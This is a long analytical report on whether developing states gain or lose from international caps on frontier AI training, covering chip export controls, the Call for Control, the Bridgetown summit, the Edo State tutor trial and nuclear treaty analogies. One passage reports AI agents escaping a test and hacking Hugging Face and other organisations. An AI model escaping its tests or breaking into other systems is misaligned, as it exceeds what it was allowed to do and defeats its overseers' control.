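The South Korean economist Ha-Joon Chang took the image for the title of his 2002 book *Kicking Away the Ladder*. He argued that Britain, the United States and most other rich countries used tariffs and subsidies while they industrialised, and that trade agreements and the conditions on international loans now keep poor countries from doing the same. Critics such as the economic historian Douglas Irwin reply that Chang gives too much credit for growth to protection and too little to stable finances, education and the rule of law.

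The comparison fits in one important way. Under a compute cap, countries that had trained their models freely would ask others to accept a restriction they had never faced, and would defend it as good for everyone. The rule could then be unfair even if its wording were the same for all. The Cairo Review essay makes a similar argument, citing the philosopher Aaron James, who holds that trade should offer fair gains to every participant. He argues that strict intellectual property rules may be fair between rich countries but deprive poorer ones of a fair chance to gain. The same objection might apply to a cap that applied equally to California and Kenya.

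But tariffs were a tool that poor countries could use immediately. A government could tax imported cloth to protect local mills while they started to learn the trade. Training a frontier model is a late step in technological development, and most states cannot yet take it. A cap at the frontier would therefore harm them in the future, and the harm would depend on how far they would have advanced without it.

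A cap would also leave governments many of the usual tools of industrial policy. They could still subsidise chips, build public computing centres, train engineers and pay local firms to adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. List's complaint applies better to rules that interfere with these activities, such as a ban on chip exports or a restriction on publishing model weights.

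The level of the threshold also matters, because engineers learn by training smaller models first. The lowest threshold among the treaty proposals is 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 chip could reach in about a month on the assumptions used earlier. A cap at that level would forbid experiments that a university could afford, which would make the ladder analogy fairly accurate.

### Four complaints within one charge

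Critics who speak of permanent dependency may be objecting to the threshold, to the chip rules that enforce it, to their lack of secure access to finished models, or to their weak position in the body that decides. A negotiator who mistakes one of these objections for another may offer a concession that doesn't address the critics' concern.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a worldwide cap, the kind of rule that would provoke complaints about its threshold. Members could answer those complaints by setting the threshold higher or building in regular increases. They could also give the ban an expiry date. Latecomers would then no longer have to persuade the leaders to lift the ban, and its supporters would have to persuade everyone to renew it. Those who fear catastrophe would see that as a serious weakness, since a few refusals could end the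 protection.

Complaints about access to chips predate compute thresholds. In 1987 US officials were still arguing over whether India could buy an American supercomputer, and they eventually licensed a mid-powered one, according to the Cairo Review essay. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and, according to the same essay, limited chip exports to all but 18 of them. African countries were in a tier with limited access (Global Voices, *The AI divide*, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule a few months later, but governments planning data centres had seen how quickly their supply of chips could change.

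A treaty could make such controls a permanent part of enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes a "pause button" for large training runs, lists export controls, licensing and restrictions on the chip supply chain among the ways to enforce a threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the latest chips conditional on joining the regime. That would reward members but also pressure any country that needs chips and dislikes the terms. The Cairo Review essay, drawing on the philosopher Laura Valentini, argues that an economic system can be so coercive that it no longer treats everyone with equal respect. That argument applies here because a signature given mainly to avoid losing a chip supply is weak evidence of consent.

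A higher threshold would only partly ease the chip problem. Inspectors could ignore more small clusters, and suppliers could sell chips for them with fewer questions. But a developer could still build a large cluster from many modest purchases, so the authorities would want to track sales well below the threshold. A lower threshold would make the problem worse, because the authorities would have to watch smaller buyers.

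Direct help with compute would do more. For the Global South, Sastry and colleagues suggest long-term technical and financial assistance and large shared facilities that several states build together.

Access to finished models is a separate matter, because companies can refuse customers whether or not a threshold exists. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a supplier can deny a state the strongest models for defending its computer networks while attackers still have models that are nearly as good. No change to the threshold would secure the state's supply. A cap would prevent suppliers from withholding models above the threshold, since nobody could lawfully train them, but suppliers could still withhold models below it. The state needs a guarantee of service, or open-weight models that it can run on its own machines.

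Guaranteed access would not satisfy some critics. The South Centre told the Dialogue that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion". *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) goes further and argues that the important inequality is now in the capacity to produce, rather than in access. By that standard, a country with cheap and reliable access to foreign models would still be dependent, even if its hospitals and businesses were doing very well.

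The complaint about the seat at the table concerns procedure, so it can't be settled with numbers. CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* (2026), an essay on the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, shows how a formal seat can suggest more influence than it gives. Nearly 90 countries and organisations signed a voluntary declaration there. On the sidelines of the summit, India became the twelfth member of Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on the supply chains for chips and AI. According to the essay, this agreement is likely to have far more influence than the declaration over who gets advanced hardware.

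The essay blames technological dependency on the absence of binding obligations, so its argument supports a binding treaty if all states negotiate it as formal equals. It also doubts that a country without billions of dollars' worth of computing power, data and talent can take part as an equal in negotiations that include both companies and governments. *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (Africa Is Country, 2026), by Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke, raises a related problem. It supports African states governing technology in the public interest, but warns that a state can declare authority over AI while still relying on foreign clouds, models and consultants.

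Delegations voting in the revision body would therefore need independent technical staff to check the leading states' claims about what a proposed threshold would allow. Without both a vote and such staff, a government might find today's threshold acceptable and still refuse to sign, because other countries would in practice choose the next one.

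## The view that frontier limits protect states that do not build frontier AI

A government can distrust the body that would set a compute threshold and still want someone to restrain the companies above it. A frontier model can do damage in a country that had no part in building it. The people there earn nothing from the developer's success and cannot vote in the state that regulates the developer. On this view, a treaty that restrained the developer would make them safer, and they would give up only training runs that nobody in their country was about to attempt.

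Two events in late 2026 suggest that some developing states find this view persuasive. In September the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed a joint call for control of frontier models, and in November Barbados co-hosted a UN summit on AI safety. Neither event produced a limit on training.

### How the argument works

Harm from a frontier model can cross borders. A criminal group can use the model to attack a foreign bank, and a pathogen designed with its help would spread wherever people travel. A model may also act without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper on international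 cooperation, concludes that governments may be unable to protect their citizens from such risks unless they work with other governments.

A developer deciding whether to train a larger model compares the revenue it expects with its own costs, including lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Harm to a hospital in Lesotho is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and it hardly enters the calculation unless some law makes the developer pay for it. The developer's home government will protect its own citizens to some extent, but it also gains tax revenue and military advantage from the company. The developer and its government may therefore both accept a risk that a state with less to gain would refuse.

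Whether a limit benefits that state depends on what the state would give up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the next generation of models would bring a small country $20 million a year in extra benefits and add a 1 per cent yearly chance of an incident costing it $3 billion. The expected loss is $30 million a year, so a limit that prevented those models would leave the country better off on average. If the chance were 0.5 per cent, the expected loss would be $15 million, and the limit would leave the country worse off on average. It might still prefer the limit, much as people buy insurance, because a single $3 billion incident could overwhelm its budget.

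Nobody knows the real figures. A country that trains no frontier models may still use them, and a limit that delayed a better medical model would delay it for patients in Lesotho too. Supporters of this view sometimes overlook this and write as if such a country would lose nothing. The claim that these states lose little from a limit on others is therefore strongest where they would get little from the next models anyway, or could get most of the benefit from models below the threshold.

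The limit must also cover the states that have frontier developers, because an agreement among states without them would remove none of the risk. UN Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledged this in September, when he urged the countries with the most advanced AI to agree on common guardrails and avoid a race that could end in "a gigantic disaster at global level", as reported in the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). Such an agreement might protect everyone, but it would also let a few governments set the pace, a danger Pakistan's foreign minister raised at the Security Council a week later.

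### Evidence that poorer states are exposed

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited the World Bank's World Development Report 2026 before the Barbados summit, saying that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). These teams find out how an attacker got into a computer network, contain the damage and warn others. The World Bank classes roughly 85 economies as high-income and about 25 as low-income, so there are nearly six teams per high-income country and one for every four low-income countries. When an AI agent breaks into a ministry's network in a country without a team, officials may have to wait for foreign help or may not notice the break-in at all.

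Gill added that many countries also lack the capacity to test models developed elsewhere. They have to rely on someone else's assurance that a model is safe. The UN's scientific panel has cautioned, in a passage quoted by The Stack, that without rigorous independent assessment this assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". Common standards could reduce the problem without every country needing its own laboratory. Guterres said in his speech to the July Dialogue in Geneva, published by the United Nations, that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology". A regulator in Malawi could then rely on a test done in Singapore, provided the test covered the way people in Malawi use the model.

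In a brief published just before the summit, the panel stressed the value of countries testing AI in their own languages. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in a language that its developer hardly tested.

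There is also good evidence that these states have had little say. A United Nations concept note, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025), counted 118 countries that took part in none of the prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Guterres said in November that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never joined any discussion on AI before. He presumably meant specialised international forums, since every UN member could take part in the General Assembly's negotiations on AI. In July he had said more bluntly that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures" (L'Orient Today).

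This evidence shows that poorer states are badly defended, but not that they have suffered more from frontier models than rich states have, or that they will. Poorer countries run fewer services on computers, so attackers have fewer targets, but a small state with one main bank or one electricity grid may have no alternative if that bank or grid fails.

The figures on response teams also support a different remedy, which is to set up more teams. A new team in a low-income country would help against ordinary ransomware as well as against a frontier model, and the country could set it up whether or not the United States and China ever agreed on a threshold. A cap on the largest training runs would not stop a smaller model from misbehaving in a creole language. The case for a limit rests on the harms that local defences could not contain, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes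 human control.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, during the annual gathering of leaders at the UN. They were responding to warnings from people inside AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The full text is on the website of the Finnish presidency, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories make three requests:

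1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before they deploy a model and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
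3. **UN members** should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. The comparison suggests more power than the Call's text does, because the only consequence the Call sets for crossing a threshold is a meeting.

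The Call has no compute threshold. Its thresholds depend on a model's capabilities, which suits states that worry about the harm a model can do to them. But capability tests come only after training, and in the July incident the agents escaped during a test, so a rule requiring tests before release would not by itself have prevented the escape. A government that took the protection argument seriously might therefore also want a compute threshold, so that inspectors could check a developer's security before training began.

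The signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and their second request would give every region the scientific capacity to judge AI systems. This partly answers the Group of 77, whose members had asked for a larger role in setting standards, but it leaves out most of what the group wanted. The text does not mention chips, finance or technology transfer, and it does not specify who would pay for the scientific capacity.

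The first list of signatories had 22 names, representing 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Five of the 20 states belong to the G77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. They made up a quarter of the signatory states but less than 4 per cent of the G77's members. According to Gill, the total had risen to 32 states and the Commission by 20 November. He did not name the additional states, so the G77's share of the later total is uncertain.

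Kenya's signature may be the most interesting of the five because Kenya represented the G77 in the negotiations that created the UN panel and the Dialogue, so its diplomats knew the group's concerns about exclusion well. President William Ruto signed anyway, though only for Kenya. Bahrain, Singapore and the Emirates are rich, and the last two are also regional centres for AI computing. None of the 20 states is a low-income country. The first list is therefore good evidence that leaders in some developing countries wanted more control of frontier AI, but poor evidence about the countries with the fewest defences.

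Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, pointed out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were missing from the first list on 22 September. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, among the largest members of the G77, were not on it either. Absence does not always mean opposition. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. A developing state also has a reason to wait, because if the big powers restrained their developers, it would be just as safe without signing.

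### The Bridgetown summit

Two months later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and no frontier developer. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often have no chance to contribute to "the rules that affect them". Hosting the summit gave Barbados a chance to influence the agenda. Other small islands had also sought a say. Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, had asked in September for small island states to have a place in global AI initiatives from the outset, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026).

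Climate change probably also helps explain the choice of host. Mottley was already well known for the Bridgetown Initiative, a 2022 plan to reform international lending for countries facing climate damage. Small islands have emitted very little carbon dioxide but face some of the worst storms. She could make much the same complaint about AI, that others build it and her country is harmed when something goes wrong.

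At the summit, somebody asked Mottley whether a frontier laboratory should be liable when an agent it built breaks into a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados needed an emergency "kill switch" for shutting out that laboratory's models. She answered yes to both and said the ability to stop using a product has to be "a condition of the sale".

Liability would deal with the externality directly. If the laboratory had to pay for damage in Barbados, it would have a financial reason to prevent that damage, whatever size of model it trained. But collecting the money would be difficult, because Barbados would have to show which company's agent had broken in and then get a court with power over the company to enforce the judgment. Compensation also comes after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns.

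The off switch Mottley wanted would let a country cut off a foreign AI company, whereas critics of dependency fear losing access to one. The switch would protect Barbados from a model that its own banks or ministries had bought, but not from an agent attacking from a server abroad, since no sale or contract would be involved. If hospitals had come to rely on the model, the government would also hesitate to use the switch unless it had a backup.

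Neither measure restricts how large a model anyone may train, and a state could insist on both without joining a treaty on compute. Mottley did not present them as a substitute for international control. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), she also wanted each country to be free to build, test and use AI as it saw fit. A strict cap would conflict with the freedom to build if Barbados ever wanted to build at the frontier, but it would have little effect on testing and use.

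The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which Xinhua describes as an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua also reports that Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. This wording is close to that of the Norwegian and Finnish call, which Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. In the published accounts, frontier control means human oversight, and none of them reports that anyone at the summit proposed a compute threshold.

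The participants combined this with proposals for a capacity-building fund and shared regional pools of chips. Developing states and safety advocates could at least agree on this package, although it was easy to support because it contained so few obligations. Berliner Zeitung described the closing statement as a political appeal from the hosts with no firm funding, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

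Guterres wanted governments to go further and develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that could not otherwise apply it. He told the opening session that no single model would suit every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Before the session, Gill had said of the proposal, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation".

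Guterres came much closer to a limit when he said in his closing remarks that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this would require developers to slow down whenever safety research fell behind, but the framework as he and Gill described it has no means of making them do so.

### What signing a non-binding call shows

The obvious objection is that leaders readily sign statements that require nothing of their governments. The Call for Control is not binding, and as Hindustan Times noted, it creates no UN agency, sets no technical thresholds and establishes no compulsory testing regime. A president can sign it without asking parliament for money. A treaty with a compute threshold might require the same government to register chips, admit inspectors and accept later revisions, and support for the Call is very weak evidence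 that it would do any of these.

The objection is largely right about signatures. They show that a leader was willing to be seen supporting international oversight while the US president was calling the threat from AI a "HOAX". Signing carried some diplomatic risk for governments that depend on American chips, including the Emirates, but probably not much, since the text contains no criticism of any country and no limits on training. Ruto and South Africa's Cyril Ramaphosa endorsed testing, shared incident reports and the exploration of a new institution, so their signatures don't show support for a training cap.

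A refusal to sign can be more informative than a signature, because a government that will not endorse exploring an international body is unlikely to accept inspections by one. The US position at the Security Council two days later fits this explanation. The explanation fits Britain less well, and many smaller states may not have had time to consider the text before its launch.

One critic, Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the US government to enforce existing laws and hold developers liable, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This could protect people in other countries sooner than a treaty would, but Brussels and Washington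 would decide whether to prosecute, and a government in Bridgetown or Nairobi could only ask them to act.

The year that Guterres proposed for negotiating a framework offers a better test than the signatures. If Kenya or Barbados uses scarce diplomatic time to press for independent evaluation of frontier models, or agrees to report on data centres in its own territory, it will have accepted a burden that the Call did not impose. A government that opposed such duties might still fear frontier AI and want the limit, but object to paying for its enforcement, particularly if the companies that created the risk paid nothing.

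## The view that development depends on adoption, not on the frontier

A poorer state might accept a limit on frontier models because it fears them, or because it has little use for them. Most of what it could gain from AI over the next few years may come from clinics, schools and tax offices that make good use of existing models. On this view, the state would lose very little from a cap on the largest training runs.

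The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives the fullest version of this view, though as advice on development, not on treaties. It describes three steps: a country adopts AI by using a tool made elsewhere, adapts AI by adjusting the tool to local languages, data and needs, and advances AI by building its own frontier models and the data centres behind them. The Bank expects adaptation to bring the largest benefits and thinks building frontier models is unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future. Five US companies plan to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said in a press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit.

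### Small tools and local conditions

Many of the World Bank's examples use very little computing power. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, beat agricultural advisers at recognising diseased leaves. In Bangladesh, clinics that used AI to check eye photographs for diabetic damage screened nearly 40 per cent more patients a day. Most of the AI that governments in lower-income countries buy for their back offices is also predictive, forecasting floods or scoring tax returns rather than writing text.

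Tools like these often fail because they fit local conditions poorly. One eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. A British tool for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients performed much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. More training compute would not have removed the difference in lighting, but local data would have helped.

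Yemi Osinbajo and Alexander Tsado apply the same reasoning to Africa. Osinbajo is a former vice president of Nigeria, and Tsado co-founded UduTech, which builds AI computing infrastructure. They recommend "sector-strong AI", meaning specialised systems for fields such as farming, health care and finance. An agricultural adviser who now supports about 2,000 farmers could reach five times as many using satellite images, weather models and disease detection by phone. If 10 million small and medium-sized African firms used AI agents for bookkeeping and customer enquiries, and each gained $5,000 a year, the total gain would be $50 billion a year. Osinbajo and Tsado estimate that all such uses would bring gains of well over $100 billion a year, and say that none of these uses requires frontier AI.

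These figures are illustrative. The $5,000 is an assumption, roughly three times annual output per person in sub-Saharan Africa. In Kenya, an AI assistant that advised small businesses over WhatsApp helped only those that were already doing well, according to the World Bank. Osinbajo and Tsado also write that their applications largely use technology from before the generative AI boom, which is true of crop-disease detection but not of AI agents that answer customers and keep accounts. Those agents depend on large language models, so a substantial part of the projected gain comes from technology that frontier developers created recently.

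Public finances are another reason to focus on adoption. In the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026), David Grigorian argues that governments with high debts have little room for costly AI industrial policy and often measure its full budgetary cost poorly. A data centre may need tax breaks and cheap electricity for years after it opens. Grigorian argues that adoption is more affordable because governments can encourage it by improving governance and the business environment.

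Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones, costs about $5 per pupil. The 100,000 chips needed to train a model like Grok 4 in about five months would cost at least $3 billion, enough to pay for Rori for 600 million pupils. A finance minister who had to choose between the two would probably be willing to give up the right to train a frontier model.

### The Edo State trial

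The best-known evidence for adoption comes from Edo State in southern Nigeria, where the World Bank tested an AI tutor in 2024. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a randomised controlled trial among pupils in the first year of senior secondary school. Places in the programme were assigned at random, so later differences between the groups should reflect the programme and not the pupils' ambition or their parents' income.

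allAfrica reported that the pupils attended public schools and that about 800 of them came to the after-school sessions in June and July 2024. Jaiyeola reports in *AI seen reducing students’ two-year work to six weeks* that the trial took place in Benin City, the state capital, and had 12 sessions over the six weeks. Pupils used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, to practise English grammar, vocabulary and writing in school computer labs, and teachers worked with them throughout.

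At the end, pupils in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and this gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. The test covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The effect was 0.23 on English alone and 0.21 on the pupils' third-term school examination. Girls had started behind the boys and caught up, according to Nairametrics' *Why Nigerian universities are grading AI in the classroom all wrong* (2026).

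Most press reports leave out the standard deviations and give the pupils' gain as a year and a half to two years of schooling in six weeks. This claim depends on treating one standard deviation as at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in low- and middle-income countries, as the World Bank does. An effect of 0.31 standard deviations then becomes about a year and a half, and the effects on English and on the school examination become about one year each.

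The rate is this high because pupils in these countries learn little in an ordinary school year. The figure therefore reflects weak schooling as well as the tutor's effect, and doesn't mean that pupils covered two years of the curriculum in 12 afternoons. Conversions also vary from study to study. Rori had a slightly larger effect, 0.36 standard deviations, but the Bank describes it as nearly one year of learning.

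The comparison group had no equivalent programme, so the result combines the effects of the chatbot, the teachers and 12 extra sessions of study. A trial that gave the other pupils the same sessions without Copilot would show how much the AI contributed. The pupils also took the test at the end of the programme, so the result does not show how much they would remember a year later.

Other trials suggest that Edo was a favourable case. The World Bank's synthesis covers 17 estimates from six studies in five countries and finds an average effect of 0.12 standard deviations, or a little over half a year of schooling by the same conversion. The Bank warns that even this may be too high, because the studies are few and small. In Türkiye, pupils who practised with either of two GPT-based chatbots did slightly worse in a later examination. The Bank attributes such results to the fact that pupils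 with unrestricted access often let the AI do the exercises for them.

San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked the Edo paper for the World Bank by running the researchers' code on another computer, and they reproduced every table and chart. The published figures match the code, but rerunning the code would also repeat any mistake in it. Only a new trial could show whether the tutor would work as well elsewhere.

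### The cost of a slowdown to the poor

The Edo result also supports the opposite conclusion about limits. An opinion piece in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny uses the trial to argue that slowing AI down would do enormous harm, a good part of it to the poorest. The writer also opposes an unregulated race and recommends investing enough in safety to let AI advance as fast as possible. The piece notes that the 2024 tutor was far weaker than the AI in a basic subscription today. If each better and cheaper model helps more pupils, every year of delay leaves some pupils with a worse education than they could have had.

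GPT-4 was among the most capable models in the world when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and pupils in Benin City were using it 15 months later. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above both the EU's threshold and the highest starting threshold in the treaty proposals. If states had adopted a worldwide cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022, OpenAI could not lawfully have trained GPT-4. Developers would probably have reached the same ability years later with better algorithms, but pupils would have gone without it until then.

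The size of that loss depends on how much a new model improves on the one before. If a better model raised each pupil's learning by a further 0.05 standard deviations (an invented figure), a million pupils would together lose the equivalent of about 235,000 years of ordinary schooling from a year's delay. The Edo trial doesn't show the real figure, because it compared having a tutor with having none. A trial that assigned an older model to some schools and a newer one to others would come much closer to measuring the loss from a slowdown.

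Supporters of a limit can also point out that poorer countries make little use of existing models. According to the World Bank, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 per cent of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68 per cent lack a consistent internet connection. Pupils in these schools gain nothing from a better model until their schools are connected. Most of these countries could make large gains for years without any progress at the frontier.

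### Whether useful tools depend on larger models

Both sides can accept the Edo result and still disagree about a cap, partly over whether the next useful tools will need models above the threshold. Medical advice is a good test because doctors are scarce and language models do very well in medical examinations. The results so far are mixed. In a Kenyan trial, a model that gave health workers alerts and feedback improved their records and their adherence to guidelines, but did not significantly improve patients' health. In Nigeria, health workers found a model's feedback helpful but could not reliably tell its good advice from its bad.

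The World Bank suggests that one cause is missing information. The model receives only what the health worker has recorded, and it lacks local and seasonal data on disease. In Rwanda, researchers who tested models on recordings of consultations found that nearly a quarter were inaudible or incomplete. A more capable model might ask better questions or make fewer mistakes for the health worker to catch, but it could not recover speech that the microphone did not pick up.

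A limit would matter more in other fields. The Bank singles out fraud detection and cyberdefence, where defenders need current models because attackers keep getting more capable. A cap would restrain lawful developers whether their models helped attackers or defenders, although criminals could still use models trained before it. Poorer countries might also benefit from discoveries made with frontier models abroad. A malaria drug found that way could save lives in a village without electricity. The drug would still need human trials, which the Bank expects to remain a bottleneck, so a faster model would shorten only part of its development.

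The other uncertainty is whether models below the threshold would keep improving. Better algorithms have so far let developers do more with the same compute, and a cap would give them more reason to look for better ones. But the Bank notes that developers typically make small models by adapting larger ones. If a cap stopped the larger models from improving, the small ones might keep improving for a while and then slow down.

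The answer also depends on how governments revise the threshold. If they left it at a fixed number of FLOP, better algorithms would keep improving the models below it, including the one behind a school's tutor. Many supporters of a cap would see this as a loophole and want to lower the threshold to keep dangerous abilities out of reach. A threshold that fell as fast as algorithms improved would hold back general-purpose models everywhere, including the tutor's. Schools could still improve the lessons around it, and developers could still train small systems for a single task. The claim that a limit hardly affects poorer states is therefore much stronger for a fixed threshold than for a falling one.

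### Adoption without ownership

Critics of dependency would object that this debate is about how good the tools are and ignores who controls them. If Edo State put Copilot in every school, Microsoft could raise the price, change the model or end the service, and the state could do little to stop it. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT less than a year after the trial. The South Centre says that access without capability is not inclusion, and on that view a successful tutor might even make matters worse, because teachers and pupils would come to rely on it.

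Advocates of adoption concede much of this. In the main messages on the web page for its *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the World Bank warns that importing AI tools is not enough and advises countries to make sure their systems work with several suppliers. In the full report, it cautions that today's cheap access may not last, partly because companies are publishing a smaller share of their leading models. Osinbajo and Tsado begin with Africa's struggle to obtain COVID-19 vaccines made elsewhere, and they want African companies to own the computing infrastructure that runs the continent's AI. Tsado's company would profit from that policy, but the argument doesn't depend on his interest.

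Supporters of this view disagree with the critics about how much a country must own. They argue that Africa could build useful computing infrastructure for tens of millions of dollars, and that a Nigerian firm with its own chips, local data and an adapted open-weight model would control most of what its customers need. A critic could reply that the firm would still depend on a foreign company to release the next model, whether or not compute is capped.

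## The view that limits are acceptable in exchange for access

A state that cares more about using AI than about building frontier models still needs chips, models and trained staff. It might therefore support a limit on frontier training, comply with it and help to enforce it at home in return for computing power, access to models, the capacity to test them, or money. Even a limit that favoured the leading states might then be acceptable, because these benefits would make up for the disadvantage.

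Governments have not yet negotiated a trade of limits for access. The G77 has asked for help without mentioning a limit. Pakistan came closest to a conditional offer in September 2026. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, report that Pakistan supported a slowdown at the frontier and warned about gatekeeping, but it did not say what it wanted in return. Researchers have proposed more detailed versions of the trade, some modeled on a nuclear treaty.

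### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which states began signing in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They are the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states. Five articles contain the exchange:

- Article I: the five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states to make them.
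- Article II: the non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire them.
- Article III: the non-nuclear states accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
- Article IV: every member keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members undertake to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible, with regard for the needs of developing areas.
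- Article VI: every member undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors can check whether non-nuclear states keep their promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards (Articles II and III). Article IV, which calls for cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology, names no quantity, date or supplier, and Article VI, which commits members to pursue disarmament negotiations, has no deadline. More than fifty years after the treaty took effect, all five of the nuclear-weapon states it recognizes still have nuclear weapons. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and the non-nuclear states could have used its expiry to press for more, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

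Much of the practical help came through the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund, which has supported cancer treatment, crop breeding and a campaign that cleared tsetse flies from Zanzibar's main island by releasing sterilised males. Donors contribute voluntarily towards a yearly target, which was roughly €90 million in the early 2020s, or well under €1 million per recipient country. The agency pays for inspections mainly from its regular budget, to which members must contribute. Inspections of the non-nuclear states therefore had more secure funding than the help those states received. Pakistan has also received this help as a member of the IAEA without ever joining the treaty, so the help was not strictly a reward for restraint.

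India also stayed out of the treaty. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, defended that decision in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", a *Foreign Affairs* article published in 1998, shortly after India tested nuclear weapons. He objected that the treaty permanently divided the world into states that could keep nuclear weapons and states that could not. More reactors or larger grants would not have met his objection, which was to the division itself. A compute cap that bound every state equally would avoid this objection, but a licence that only the existing leaders could obtain would come much closer to what Singh attacked.

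India's first nuclear test, in 1974, shows why suppliers hesitate to share. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export restrictions. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty outside the group then depended for access on rules they had not written. In 2008 the group exempted India, which could then buy reactors and fuel without signing the treaty. The exemption gave countries that had signed reason to question what they had gained from their restraint.

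Pakistan fared worse. The essay *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* describes decades of US sanctions over the country's nuclear programme and concludes that the United States had only ever leased its expertise. It argues that American exports of AI come on the same terms.

### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The money in an AI bargain might come through a Global Fund for AI, which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which explains how the fund could work, sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have weak electricity and internet connections, few experts and usually no national AI strategy, while tier 4 countries train large models. With $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund could help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two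 to four years. A tier 1 country typically has some basic computing equipment in its universities or ministries and is trying out AI in fields such as health and farming.

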